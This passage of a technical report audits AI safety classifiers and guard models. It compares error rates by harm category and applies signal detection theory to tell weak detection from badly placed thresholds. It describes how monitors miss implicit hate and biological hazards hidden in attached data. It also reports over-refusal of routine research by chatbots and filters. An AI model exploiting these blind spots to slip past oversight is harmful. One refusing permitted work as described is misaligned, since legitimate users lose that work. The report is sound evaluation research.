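Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, dealt with mismatched sources by generating harmful and harmless items together. They collected more than 150 policy documents from areas such as social media, finance and law, and extracted over 1,000 rules in more than 400 risk categories. They had a language model with weak or no safety training write items that broke each rule, then used a second prompt to produce safe items on the same topic that complied with it. The benchmark has more than 100,000 items.

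Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard models on a benchmark that gives each harm category its own benign look-alikes. The benchmark also aims for equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, which makes F1 easier to compare between categories than in most benchmarks. The gaps between categories were still large. On rules from Instagram's policies, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. For comparison, a filter that flagged everything would score 0.667 on a balanced set.

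On the social media items, precision averaged 70.1% and recall 47.9%. Kang and colleagues conclude that guard models trade more misses for fewer false alarms. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, these averages imply a miss rate of 52% and a false-alarm rate of roughly 20%, which supports the conclusion. A 20% false-alarm rate is still high, although the harmless items are deliberately hard to tell from harmful ones, unlike ordinary traffic.

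#### Newer versions can be worse at some categories

Kang and colleagues compared four generations of Llama Guard on 23 Instagram categories. Average F1 rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. Misinformation had the largest reported improvement, from 0.045 to 0.692. Hate speech peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth, while harassment and child sexual exploitation improved only modestly or inconsistently.

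They interpret this as broader coverage at some cost to common categories. Their results for other policies show much larger losses:

| F1 on items based on | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law (GDPR) | 64.4% | 32.7% | 6.0% |
| EU AI Act | 47.8% | 37.0% | 5.3% |
| Rules for generated code | 51.0% | 13.8% | 39.0% |
| Social media community rules | 60.9% | 63.3% | 65.9% |

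An operator who upgraded from the second version to the fourth because of the social media results would have lost nearly all detection of violations of the two European laws.

#### What the benchmark can't separate

Many of the lowest scores probably reflect what a product was designed to detect. On the GDPR items, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety has an F1 of 0.5% and OpenAI's older text moderation service has 0%, but both services screen for things like hate and violence. Identity misrepresentation isn't among OpenAI's thirteen categories either, so the average F1 of 0.273 for that category includes systems not designed to detect it. The misses still matter to an operator who needs that rule enforced, but improving the classifier may not fix them.

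The pairs also have a weakness, because language models wrote both halves. A filter could score well by recognising the style of the rewritten half, or score badly because that half still contains something harmful.

Similar scores across categories don't always mean a classifier works well. Llama Guard 3 1B, one of the 19 models, has an F1 between 46% and 52% in all twelve policy areas, while the larger 8B version ranges from 14% to 82%. The 1B model also has the higher average, 48.5% to 42.3%, which Kang and colleagues take as evidence that larger guard models aren't always better. But its F1 and recall imply a precision of about 50% in every area, which is what random flagging would achieve on a balanced set. Its scores are similar because it can't tell the safe and unsafe examples in each pair apart.

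The fault may lie partly in the test or in how the team ran the model. Cruz Filho and colleagues found that the same small model flagged only 11.5% of harmless prompts and categorized harmful ones almost as well as the 8B version.

### A result with small gaps

Good guard models can also have fairly even results. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports F1 by category for its guard model, LR-Guard, and for an earlier model used to train it. On 14 categories of WildGuardMix, a public safety data set, LR-Guard's F1 ranges from 84.9% for social stereotypes and discrimination to 100% for hate speech. It scores 98.7% on violence and 88.1% on sexual content. The earlier model's results are very similar.

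The real gaps are probably wider than these figures suggest. If each category's test contains only harmful items, precision is always 100%, and recall follows from F1:

$$R = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

The published numbers fit this reading. On discrimination, the two models score 84.85% and 86.57%, exactly the scores that 28 and 29 detections out of 38 harmful items would give. The other categories also match small whole-number counts. On this reading, LR-Guard's recall would range from 74% to 100%, a gap of 26 points instead of 15. If there are only 38 discrimination items, the 95% interval for the 74% recall on discrimination runs from 58% to 85%.

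Both models had also trained on WildGuardMix, so the test items resemble their training data, and the category results come from a single training run. On AEGIS2.0, a data set that this version of LR-Guard had not trained on, its overall false-alarm rate was 40%, compared with 6% on WildGuardMix, and its recall was 94%, compared with 87%. Islam and colleagues don't break these results down by category, so it is unclear whether LR-Guard's results are as even across categories on other data.

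### Gaps inside the hate category

A category can have a good average while the filter fails for some of the people it is meant to protect. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services between March and July 2024, using four data sets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. Google's service did worst for some groups. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements about minorities, it flagged 385 of 400 items about Jewish people. Since 200 of the 400 were hateful, at least 185 of the flagged items were harmless.

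Hartmann and colleagues also compared groups using a version of AUC in which half of the items concern the group and half come from the whole data set. On ToxiGen, Google scored 0.41 for disability and 0.76 for women, while OpenAI scored 0.93 and 0.82. Including items from the whole data set probably makes differences between groups look smaller than they are. Still, the group that one service handles worst can be the one that another handles best, so an auditor can't assume that one product's known weakness applies to another.

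Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measured only false alarms. They divided the false-alarm rate for text about a group by the rate for the whole data set, so a value of 2 means that harmless text about the group is flagged twice as often as harmless text overall. OpenAI's highest value was 5.05, for text about men in a data set made up mostly of film and television summaries. The overall false-alarm rate there was only about 3%, so the rate for men was about 15%. On comments and social media posts, its highest value was 2.19, for text about non-Christian religions, but the overall rate was about 20%, so roughly 44% of the harmless texts about those religions were flagged.

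The services were also more likely to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about sexual orientation as sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. False alarms in one harm category can therefore mostly affect one group of people. The film and television labels are only a rough standard, because Proebsting and colleagues treated a summary as harmless if the film or programme had an age rating suitable for teenagers.

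Both of these audits compare groups using different texts, so one group's items may simply be harder to classify. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, avoided this by inserting the names of 125 groups into the same sentence templates. They generated 958,500 hateful sentences and ran them through seven systems. OpenAI's moderation service gave an average score of 0.81 when the target was Christians and 0.42 when it was "woke people". Fasching and Lelkes estimated that the service flags anything above about 0.40 for every group, so the same insult is more likely to go unflagged when it targets a group that gets lower scores.

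Some of that difference may be intentional. OpenAI's policy treats abuse of groups without protected status as harassment, not hate, and its list of protected characteristics doesn't include political affiliation. But the policy can't explain why systems disagree about protected groups. For hateful sentences about Asian people, average scores ranged from 0.63 for Perspective API to nearly 1.0 for Mistral's moderation service. Template sentences are much simpler than real abuse, so the experiment isolates the effect of a group's name better than it estimates how much hate speech a platform would miss.

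### Which findings hold across audits

The best-supported pattern is that filters miss more hate speech when it contains no slurs or open abuse. Hartmann and colleagues tested five services on two data sets of mostly implicit hate and two of explicit hate. All five missed a larger share of the hate speech in both implicit sets than in either explicit one. Perspective API missed 75% and 55% in the implicit sets and 21% in each explicit set. False alarms were high on HateXplain, a set of short posts with explicit language, where every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless items.

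In these results, OpenAI's stated miss rate on ToxiGen is 33%, but its stated accuracy implies a miss rate of about 54%. The pattern holds with either figure.

The evidence that threats are especially hard to detect is inconclusive. Threatening harassment has the lowest AUPRC of OpenAI's categories, but differences in base rates, which are unknown, could explain this. Threats have the lowest average recall in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, but half of the models caught a larger share of threats than of profanity from the same main source.

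Audits can also produce different results for the same model and category. Llama Guard 4 caught 33% of the hate speech in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark. In Kang and colleagues' Instagram test, its F1 for hate speech was 0.734, which requires a recall of at least about 58%. The first set relies heavily on toxicity scores for its labels, and the second consists of generated violations of Instagram's rules. Both results can be right for their own items, but neither measures Llama Guard 4's recall on hate speech in general.

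Two audits disagree about how hard self-harm is to detect relative to other categories. It was the easiest category in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, ahead of violence, but in *BELLS-O* average detection was more than 12 points lower for self-harm than for physical harm. An operator who had read only the first audit might test self-harm last, even though the second gives reason to test it early.

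## Telling weak detection from a badly placed threshold

A filter may miss most threats because it can't tell them from harmless text, or because its threshold is too high for them even though it scores them well above harmless text. The miss rate can be the same in both cases, but an operator can change a threshold quickly, while poor ranking requires a better classifier.

Signal detection theory separates weak detection from a badly placed threshold. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the early 1950s, and *Signal detection theory and psychophysics* (Green and Swets, 1966) applied it to human perception. Swets later took it into medicine and other fields where people make yes-or-no judgements from uncertain evidence.

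*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the idea with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. Healthy eyes in the example have pressures from 0 to 40, and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. Because the ranges overlap, every cut-off produces some errors. A doctor can look for better evidence, which shrinks the overlap, or move the cut-off, which only reduces misses by adding false alarms, or the reverse. For a content classifier, the score corresponds to eye pressure, harmful items to diseased eyes, and the category's benign look-alikes to healthy eyes.

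### Measuring how far apart the scores are

The simplest version of the theory assumes that harmful and harmless scores each follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and that both curves have the same standard deviation. Detectability, or d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. An auditor can calculate it from recall $R$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ at a single threshold:

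$$d' = z(R) - z(F)$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left, so $z(0.16)$ is about −1, $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. If a filter catches 84% of harmful items and flags 16% of look-alikes, its threshold is one standard deviation below the average score of the harmful items and one above the average score of the look-alikes. The two averages are two standard deviations apart, so d′ is 2.

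The same two rates also locate the threshold. Its distance from the midpoint between the averages is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(R) + z(F)]$$

A positive $c$ means that the filter flags sparingly, and a negative one that it flags freely.

The two numbers can correct a misleading accuracy figure. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people in a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces they have seen and wrongly recognises 16% of new ones. The other's rates are 98% and 50%. With equal numbers of old and new faces, the first person is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%. Both have a d′ of about 2, and the second person's accuracy is lower because they say yes more readily.

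A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z-value. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes a common correction, which is to add half an item to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes) before calculating the rates.

Under the bell-curve assumption, d′ also determines AUC. Take one harmful item and one look-alike at random and subtract the look-alike's score from the other. In units of the common standard deviation, the difference has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two scores add up. AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

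$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ turns a z-value back into a proportion. The table shows what different values mean for a filter. Its third column gives the miss rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equal.

| d′ | AUC | Miss rate when both error rates are equal | Look-alikes flagged in order to catch 90% of harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 40% | 78% |
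| 1 | 0.76 | 31% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 16% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 7% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 2% | 0.3% |

Even with an AUC of 0.92, a filter that catches nine in ten harmful items also flags about a quarter of the harmless look-alikes.

### Three categories under one threshold

Suppose a filter applies a threshold of 2 to everything, and that scores in every category have a standard deviation of 1.

| Category | Average score, look-alikes | Average score, harmful items | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | AUC |
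|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 16% | 16% | 2 | 0.92 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 50% | 2% | 2 | 0.92 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 93% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.64 |

The filter separates harmful items from look-alikes as well in category B as in A, although miss rates alone suggest that A is in fair shape and the other two categories need work. All of B's scores are one point lower, so the shared threshold is too high for them. A threshold of 1 for B would give it A's error rates, 16% each.

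No threshold separates category C's harmful items from its look-alikes well. At 0.25, halfway between the two groups' average scores, the filter would miss 40% of the harmful items and flag 40% of the look-alikes. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 would reduce misses to 16% but flag 69% of the look-alikes.

Lowering the shared threshold to 1 would fix B, but the filter would then flag half of A's look-alikes. B needs its own threshold, and the operator needs a way to tell which items it should apply to.

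The choice of harmless items matters too. If the auditor tested both A and B against one pool of harmless text with an average score of 0, d′ would be 3 for A and 2 for B. The filter would seem to detect A better, when in fact it gives all text about A, harmful or not, a higher score. Landy describes experiments in which signals of several strengths share one set of blank trials. The false-alarm rate is then the same for every strength, so any difference in recall becomes a difference in d′. An audit with a common pool of harmless text works the same way, so it can never identify a category like B.

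### Deciding what to fix

For each category, the auditor needs the scores of harmful items and of their harmless look-alikes. AUC comes directly from the scores, and d′ from the two error rates at the current threshold. The auditor then looks for a threshold at which both error rates are acceptable. What counts as acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If such a threshold exists, the operator should move to it; otherwise, the detector has to improve.

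The audit of violence and threats earlier in the report gives a less clear-cut case than A, B and C. The filter caught 98% of the violence and flagged 6% of its look-alikes, for a d′ of 3.6. It caught 45% of the threats and flagged 15% of their look-alikes, for a d′ of 0.9 and, if the bell-curve assumption holds, an AUC of 0.74. The threshold is somewhat high for threats, with a $c$ of 0.6, but most of the problem is weak detection. Moving the threshold to the midpoint would still leave 32% misses and 32% false alarms, and catching 90% of threats would mean flagging about 64% of the look-alikes.

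That conclusion holds despite sampling error, since an approximate 95% interval for d′, with 100 threats and 200 look-alikes, runs from 0.6 to 1.2. A poor choice of negatives would change it, however. Measured against ordinary traffic, where the filter flagged only 2% of harmless items, d′ for threats would be 1.9, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that lowering the threshold would be enough.

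Auditors sometimes use a simpler measure, Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. It is 0.68 for category A and 0.48 for B, so it mixes detectability with the position of the threshold. J is reasonable for describing how well a filter works at its current setting, but not for diagnosing what is wrong with it. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) uses J to compare how chatbots handle biology prompts, and even J is a large improvement on the refusal rate alone. On the project's leaderboard, nine models refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on benign prompts run from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. At 95% recall, these rates correspond to d′ values of 3.5 and 0.3. The benchmark has only 15 clearly dangerous prompts, so the 95% is a rough figure.

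Rewriting a guard model's instructions takes little effort, but it may only move the threshold. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 chatbots the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. The average $c$ was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. For a model with a d′ of 2.3, lowering $c$ from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 72% to 80%, and of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

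The prompts had much less effect on d′. It averaged 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence, and most other differences between kinds of prompt were not statistically significant. The choice of model affected d′ far more. Gupta and Tanwisuth studied chatbots' refusals, not guard models' verdicts, and used only 28 to 30 requests for each of the three most advanced models. Still, an operator who rewrites a guard model's policy and sees recall rise should check whether false alarms on the look-alikes rose too before concluding that detection improved.

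### Guard models on biology tasks

In August 2026, LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reported a test of six guard models, including Shieldstral. The test used 33 "red-team" tasks that conceal a biological hazard and 40 routine research tasks. The testers put each task's data files into the text that the guard model read, ran every task three times and took the majority verdict. Three of the models gave these results, from which d′ follows:

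| | Threats caught | Routine tasks refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | −0.1 |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% | −0.2 |

Llama Guard 4 caught about eight times as many threats as Nemotron, but much of that gap comes from their different thresholds. A model with Nemotron's d′ that refused 55% of routine tasks would catch about 48% of the threats. With so few tasks, even Llama Guard 4's advantage over guessing is uncertain, since the 95% interval for its d′ runs from about 0 to 1.2.

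The model's explanations are another reason for doubt. It cited the category that covers biological weapons 34 times on routine research and 3 times on threats. When it caught a threat, it mostly cited "code interpreter abuse". LatchBio suggests it was reacting to the presence of a script or data file.

Shieldstral returns a score, so the testers could try every threshold. Its AUC was 0.41, so a random routine task scored higher than a random threat more often than not. The average score was 0.005 for threats and 0.072 for routine tasks. The most accurate threshold flagged nothing, so it was right only on the 40 routine tasks. Shieldstral belongs with category C, and no threshold would make it useful on these tasks.

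It is less certain that the classifier ranks threats below routine work. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives a formula for the standard error of an AUC. For an AUC of 0.41 with 33 and 40 items, the result is about 0.07, so the 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 0.54 and includes 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. An operator also should not try to exploit the reversed order by flagging low scores, because most ordinary harmless text presumably scores near zero too.

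The tasks were also unusually hard for this kind of filter. They come from a larger benchmark, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), built from 46 red-team and 61 routine tasks. The red-team tasks were written to avoid obvious warning words. Their hazard is hidden in attached data, and finding it takes analysis that guard models have no tools to do. The routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming vocabulary. A classifier that responds to vocabulary will therefore tend to score the routine tasks as more harmful than the red-team ones, though it might do much better on open requests for help with a weapon. Wintermute and colleagues also warn that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", so some refusals may reflect a stricter policy rather than an error.

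The full benchmark covered 16 combinations of AI model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rates. Systems that differ mainly in their thresholds would produce this pattern, and since nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks, none of those thresholds did much to separate the two. Most refusals came from filters that the AI companies run outside the model.

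LatchBio has a commercial interest in the results because it builds AI tools for biology, as its page *Latch Biosecurity* shows, and filters that block routine research hinder that work. Its staff also helped write the benchmark. Outsiders can't check most of the tasks because access to the full set is restricted, a normal precaution for such material. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. LatchBio puts Nemotron's overall accuracy at roughly 28%, but the rates in the table imply about 52%.

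### When the bell curves don't fit

Calculating d′ from one pair of rates assumes that harmful and harmless scores are equally spread out. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, calls this "a restrictive assumption not supported by data". Plotting $z(R)$ against $z(F)$ at several thresholds tests the assumption. Equal spreads give a straight line with a slope of 1, and a slope below 1 means that the harmful scores are more spread out. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, collected examples from psychology, medical imaging, weather forecasting and other fields, and their slopes were generally between 0.5 and 1.5.

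Suppose the scores of harmful items in category B had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. At the threshold of 2, the filter would still miss 50% of these items and flag 2% of the look-alikes, so the auditor would still calculate a d′ of 2 and expect lowering the threshold to 1 to cut misses to 16%. Misses would fall only to 31%, and the apparent d′ would drop to 1.5 even though the classifier had not changed.

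Guard models can show the same effect. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen Guard's error rates give a d′ of 1.1 when "controversial" verdicts count as unsafe and 1.4 when they count as safe, even though the model and the items are the same. The slope between the two points is about 0.8.

A corrected measure, $d_a$, divides the distance between the averages by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. It would be about 1.3 in the altered category B, whatever the threshold. But it still assumes that the scores follow bell curves, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how it can mislead. Cacioli measured how well three language models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones on factual questions, and found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions. By $d_a$, a Mistral model did better than one of Meta's, 1.97 to 1.39, and Cacioli concluded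 that the Mistral model needed only a different threshold. By AUC, the Meta model did better, 0.773 to 0.713. Cacioli advises caution about the Mistral model's $d_a$, which fell to around 1.5 when he grouped the scores differently.

Many safety scores also crowd close to 0 or 1. Crowding alone doesn't change the ranking. As Swets explains, any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the curve of recall against false alarms unchanged. A filter that gave every threat 0.01 and every look-alike 0.001 would have an AUC of 1.0 but miss every threat at a threshold of 0.5. But averages and standard deviations of such scores are a poor basis for d′, because a handful of items near 1 can dominate them. Rounding is a worse problem, because no threshold can separate two items scored 0.004 and 0.001 once an interface reports both as 0.00.

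Crowding at both ends can also mean that a category contains two different groups. Suppose a filter scores half of all threats near 1 and can't distinguish the other half from harmless text. At a 2% false-alarm rate it misses 49% of threats, almost the same as in category B, and the calculated d′ is again about 2. But if the operator lowers the threshold until the false-alarm rate reaches 16%, the filter still misses 42% of threats, compared with 16% in B. Its AUC is 0.75, while the formula predicts 0.92. An auditor can't distinguish these cases from one pair of error rates, so a filter that returns only verdicts doesn't provide enough information to choose between the two repairs.

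An auditor who has the scores can avoid the bell curves. To draw the empirical curve, the auditor tries every observed score as a threshold and records recall and the false-alarm rate. Counting the pairs of harmful and harmless items that the filter ranks correctly then gives the AUC, and Hanley and McNeil show that this count needs no assumption about the shape of the scores. In their example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale. Counting pairs gave an AUC of 0.893, and fitting bell curves gave 0.911. The gap was small even on such a coarse scale, but a service that reports only a few severity levels limits the auditor to that many thresholds.

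Two categories with the same AUC can have different miss rates in the range where the filter will run, so the whole curve is more informative than its area. If the operator can tolerate flagging 1% of harmless look-alikes, the relevant figure is recall at that false-positive rate. In a sample of 200 look-alikes, 1% is only two examples, so the auditor should collect more before recommending a threshold at that rate.

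## Why the same classifier does worse on some categories

A filter can miss most threats for any of three reasons, each needing a different fix: its developer had few examples of them to train on, the policy never mentioned them, or the people who labelled the training data couldn't agree on what counts as a threat.

### Too few training examples

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the correct labels. When developers average the loss over all items, each category counts in proportion to its size:

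$$L = \sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{N} L_c$$

Here $L_c$ is the average loss on the $n_c$ items in group $c$, and $N$ is the total number of items. Harmless items are one of the groups. Llama Guard's dataset has 3,915 prompts on criminal planning and 89 on self-harm, so cutting the average loss on criminal planning by 0.01 lowers the overall loss as much as cutting the average loss on self-harm by 0.44.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built an early version of its moderation service. Self-harm made up 0.09% of randomly chosen texts from OpenAI's traffic, so labelling 2,000 of them would yield about two examples. The team instead used active learning, in which the current classifier scores a large pool of texts and people label mainly those with high scores or the most uncertain ones. Of the texts chosen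 this way, 1.85% involved self-harm, or 37 in 2,000.

The team compared active learning with random sampling by starting from the same 6,000 labelled texts and adding about 2,000 in each of three rounds. Active learning improved results more than random sampling in every category. This supports the idea that a category's share of the training data contributes to uneven error rates, but it doesn't isolate that cause, because active learning also selects harder harmless texts.

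Comparisons between categories are less convincing evidence that rarity hurts performance. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) built classifiers from 138,000 forum comments in Singlish, the English creole of Singapore. "Toxic", the only category with thousands of positive examples, had an AUPRC of 0.827, and the other six scored between 0.413 and 0.514. But a higher base rate raises AUPRC by itself, and among those six, the scores show no clear relation to the number of examples. Self-harm scored 0.507 with 82 examples, and sexual content 0.485 with 695. Foo and Khoo trained a separate classifier for each category, so common harms couldn't outweigh rare ones in a shared loss.

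Classifiers don't always do worse on categories with fewer examples. In tests by Inan and colleagues, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.842 on self-harm prompts, its rarest category, and only 0.692 on sexual content, which had three times as many examples. *Falcon* (2025) also reports strong results on rare categories for a model that judges images together with text. A language model may need few examples of a harm if its general training text already covers the subject.

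If the classifier misses even plain violations of a rule it was trained to enforce, the likely cause is a shortage of training examples. An auditor who can fine-tune the classifier can test this by adding 100, 300 and then 1,000 examples and checking whether recall keeps rising at the same false-alarm rate.

Developers can collect more examples or give the existing ones more weight. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) uses training data in which only 3.6% of the items are harmful, and ordinary fine-tuning worked poorly on it. The researchers compared six strategies, including counting errors on harmful items more heavily, repeating harmful items and discarding harmless ones, and chose one for each of five classifiers.

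Balancing the training data doesn't always help, though. Chu and colleagues found that training on a natural mix, with 7.2% unsafe items, gave higher precision at most levels of recall than training on a balanced one. Their experiment varied the balance between harmful and harmless items, not between kinds of harm. Balance is also hard to achieve. Google's team spread the synthetic data for *ShieldGemma* evenly over harm types, but after filtering and human labelling, the test set had 895 items of hate speech, 239 of harassment, 70 of violence and 40 of obscenity. Google published no results for the last two, although the model covers both.

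New examples should also resemble the traffic the classifier will screen. When Markov and colleagues added 69,000 synthetic texts to their public training data, AUPRC for self-harm rose only from 0.063 to 0.086. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's own traffic raised it to 0.621.

### Harms outside the policy

Sometimes the developer never taught the classifier the category at all. When Inan and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service in 2023, it had no category for weapons or drugs:

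| Prompts about | OpenAI recall | OpenAI AUPRC | AUPRC from guessing | Llama Guard recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 80.0% | 0.417 | 0.012 | 88.5% |
| Violence and hate | 38.8% | 0.666 | 0.195 | 86.8% |
| Sexual content | 32.4% | 0.231 | 0.038 | 81.1% |
| Criminal planning | 20.8% | 0.596 | 0.351 | 88.4% |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 5.7% | 0.035 | 0.022 | 94.3% |
| Controlled substances | 0.8% | 0.085 | 0.073 | 91.0% |

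The published precision figures imply that OpenAI's service flagged about 3% of harmless prompts, which is a higher rate than for requests about drugs. Lowering the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because the AUPRC for weapons and drugs was barely above guessing. The samples were small (the detection rates match 2 out of 35 for guns and 1 out of 133 for drugs), but the upper ends of the 95% intervals are still only about 19% and 4%. Llama Guard had the advantage of being tested on its own developer's policy.

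OpenAI has since added its two "illicit" categories.

*StepGuard* (2026) tested the effect of training-data coverage directly. Guard models built for AI agents did worse than ordinary ones on a benchmark of openly harmful requests, and the researchers suspected that the training data contained too few such requests. Adding 1,000 examples raised their model's F1 by 7.8 points on that benchmark and lowered it by only 0.2 on another. Kang and colleagues also attribute the gaps in their benchmark to under-represented risks, but infer this from the gaps themselves.

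Low recall alone doesn't show that a classifier's training data lacks coverage, because a high threshold also lowers recall. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that OpenAI's service blocked 46% of harmful medical queries with almost no false alarms, and suggests that the service's training data didn't cover disguised medical harm well. But a filter that catches 46% of harmful queries while flagging 0.1% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 3, which means it separates the two groups well. The threshold may be too high for medical queries, and an auditor should check this before asking for retraining.

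The signs of missing coverage are a recall close to the false-alarm rate, an AUC near 0.5, and no mention of the harm in the developer's policy. The remedy is to add the category to the policy and the training data. If a guard model's policy is part of its instructions, an operator can try adding the category there first. On OpenAI's test data, naming OpenAI's categories in Llama Guard's instructions raised its overall AUPRC from 0.837 to 0.847, and adding descriptions and a few examples of each category raised it to 0.872.

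An operator who shortens Llama Guard's category list to save processing time may also accidentally switch off detection of the categories they remove. Inan and colleagues trained the model to ignore categories missing from its instructions, by removing the violated categories from some training prompts and changing the labels to "safe".

Developers can find harms that a policy doesn't cover by letting labellers describe violations in their own words. *Aegis2.0* (2025) had twelve specific unsafe categories and an "Other" option with free text. The free-text responses revealed at least nine more categories, each with few examples.

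### Labellers who disagree

Vague definitions produce inconsistent labels, which make training harder and limit the score any classifier can get. Suppose labellers label 90 of 100 real violations correctly, but also label 20 harmless texts as violations. A perfect classifier would flag all 100 real violations, but these include only 90 of the 110 texts labelled as violations, so its measured recall would be 82%. The other 10 texts it flagged would count as false alarms.

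Researchers often measure agreement with kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), four people labelled 158 song segments. Kappa was 0.84 for profanity, 0.75 for drug references, 0.64 for violence and 0.50 for gang references. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping but only 0.18 for erasure and 0.09 for pity.

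Raw agreement can be misleading for rare harms. If two labellers each mark 20 texts out of 1,000, and 10 of those texts are the same, they agree on 98% of the texts, but kappa is only 0.49. In Foo and Khoo's results, all three crowd workers agreed on 95.5% of texts for self-harm and 67.3% for "toxic", but part of that difference comes from the rarity of self-harm.

Human agreement on "toxic" was low, yet it had the highest AUPRC of Foo and Khoo's categories, so low agreement doesn't always mean a low AUPRC. Foo and Khoo took their training labels from three language models and kept only the texts on which all three agreed, which probably removed many of the disputed texts.

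*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested whether better training could make up for disagreement among labellers, using posts they had split between "hate" and "offensive". It trained models on the majority label, on the full distribution of votes, and with a separate output for each labeller, but none of these methods restored accuracy on the disputed posts. Of the pairs of labellers who chose different labels, 73% had highlighted largely the same words, so they probably saw the same evidence but disagreed about when offensive language counts as hate. This disagreement matters for a filter that blocks only hate, but not for one that blocks both hate and offensive language.

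The labels may be at fault when trained annotators disagree on the same texts that the classifier gets wrong, and when the classifier's errors mostly disappear on texts with unanimous labels. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), new annotators agreed with the original safe or harmful label on only 72.5% of prompts from WildGuardMix. If the new labels are right, a perfect classifier would be 72.5% accurate when measured against the old ones.

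More precise rules are the main remedy. *CoPE* (2025) recommends replacing a ban on "offensive" content about protected groups with a definition of the forbidden act and a list of the groups. Otherwise, a model can do well in training by learning what generally seems objectionable instead of following the written policy. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions with labellers on borderline cases. They also checked each category separately, using ten texts that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%.

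Relabelling should include items on which the filter and the original label agree, because correcting only the labels that conflict with the filter's output can raise its score but never lower it. The "de-noised" results in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) use this kind of selective correction.

### Harm that depends on context

A classifier that relies on explicit words will do worse in categories where people can do harm without them. For example, the words "I'll kill you" are themselves evidence of a threat, but "I know when your daughter leaves school" is a threat only in some conversations.

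Markov and colleagues removed words from training texts for as long as their classifier's score stayed above 0.8, which cut the average length from 722 characters to 16. They estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. A few explicit words were therefore enough for a high score, but the experiment doesn't show how the classifier scores harmful text without them.

Other evidence is mostly correlational. Published audits find more misses for implicit hate speech than for explicit hate speech, but they compare different texts. *ReasoningShield* (2025) introduces a guard model for the written reasoning of AI models and reports that the items the model wrongly rated safe often involved misinformation that takes outside knowledge to recognise. Local slang causes similar errors. In Singapore, "ceca", the abbreviation of a trade agreement with India, is also a slur for Indians.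 Foo and Khoo found that OpenAI's service, Perspective API and Llama Guard misclassified examples of this kind. The filters seemed to do better when the text contained offensive English words.

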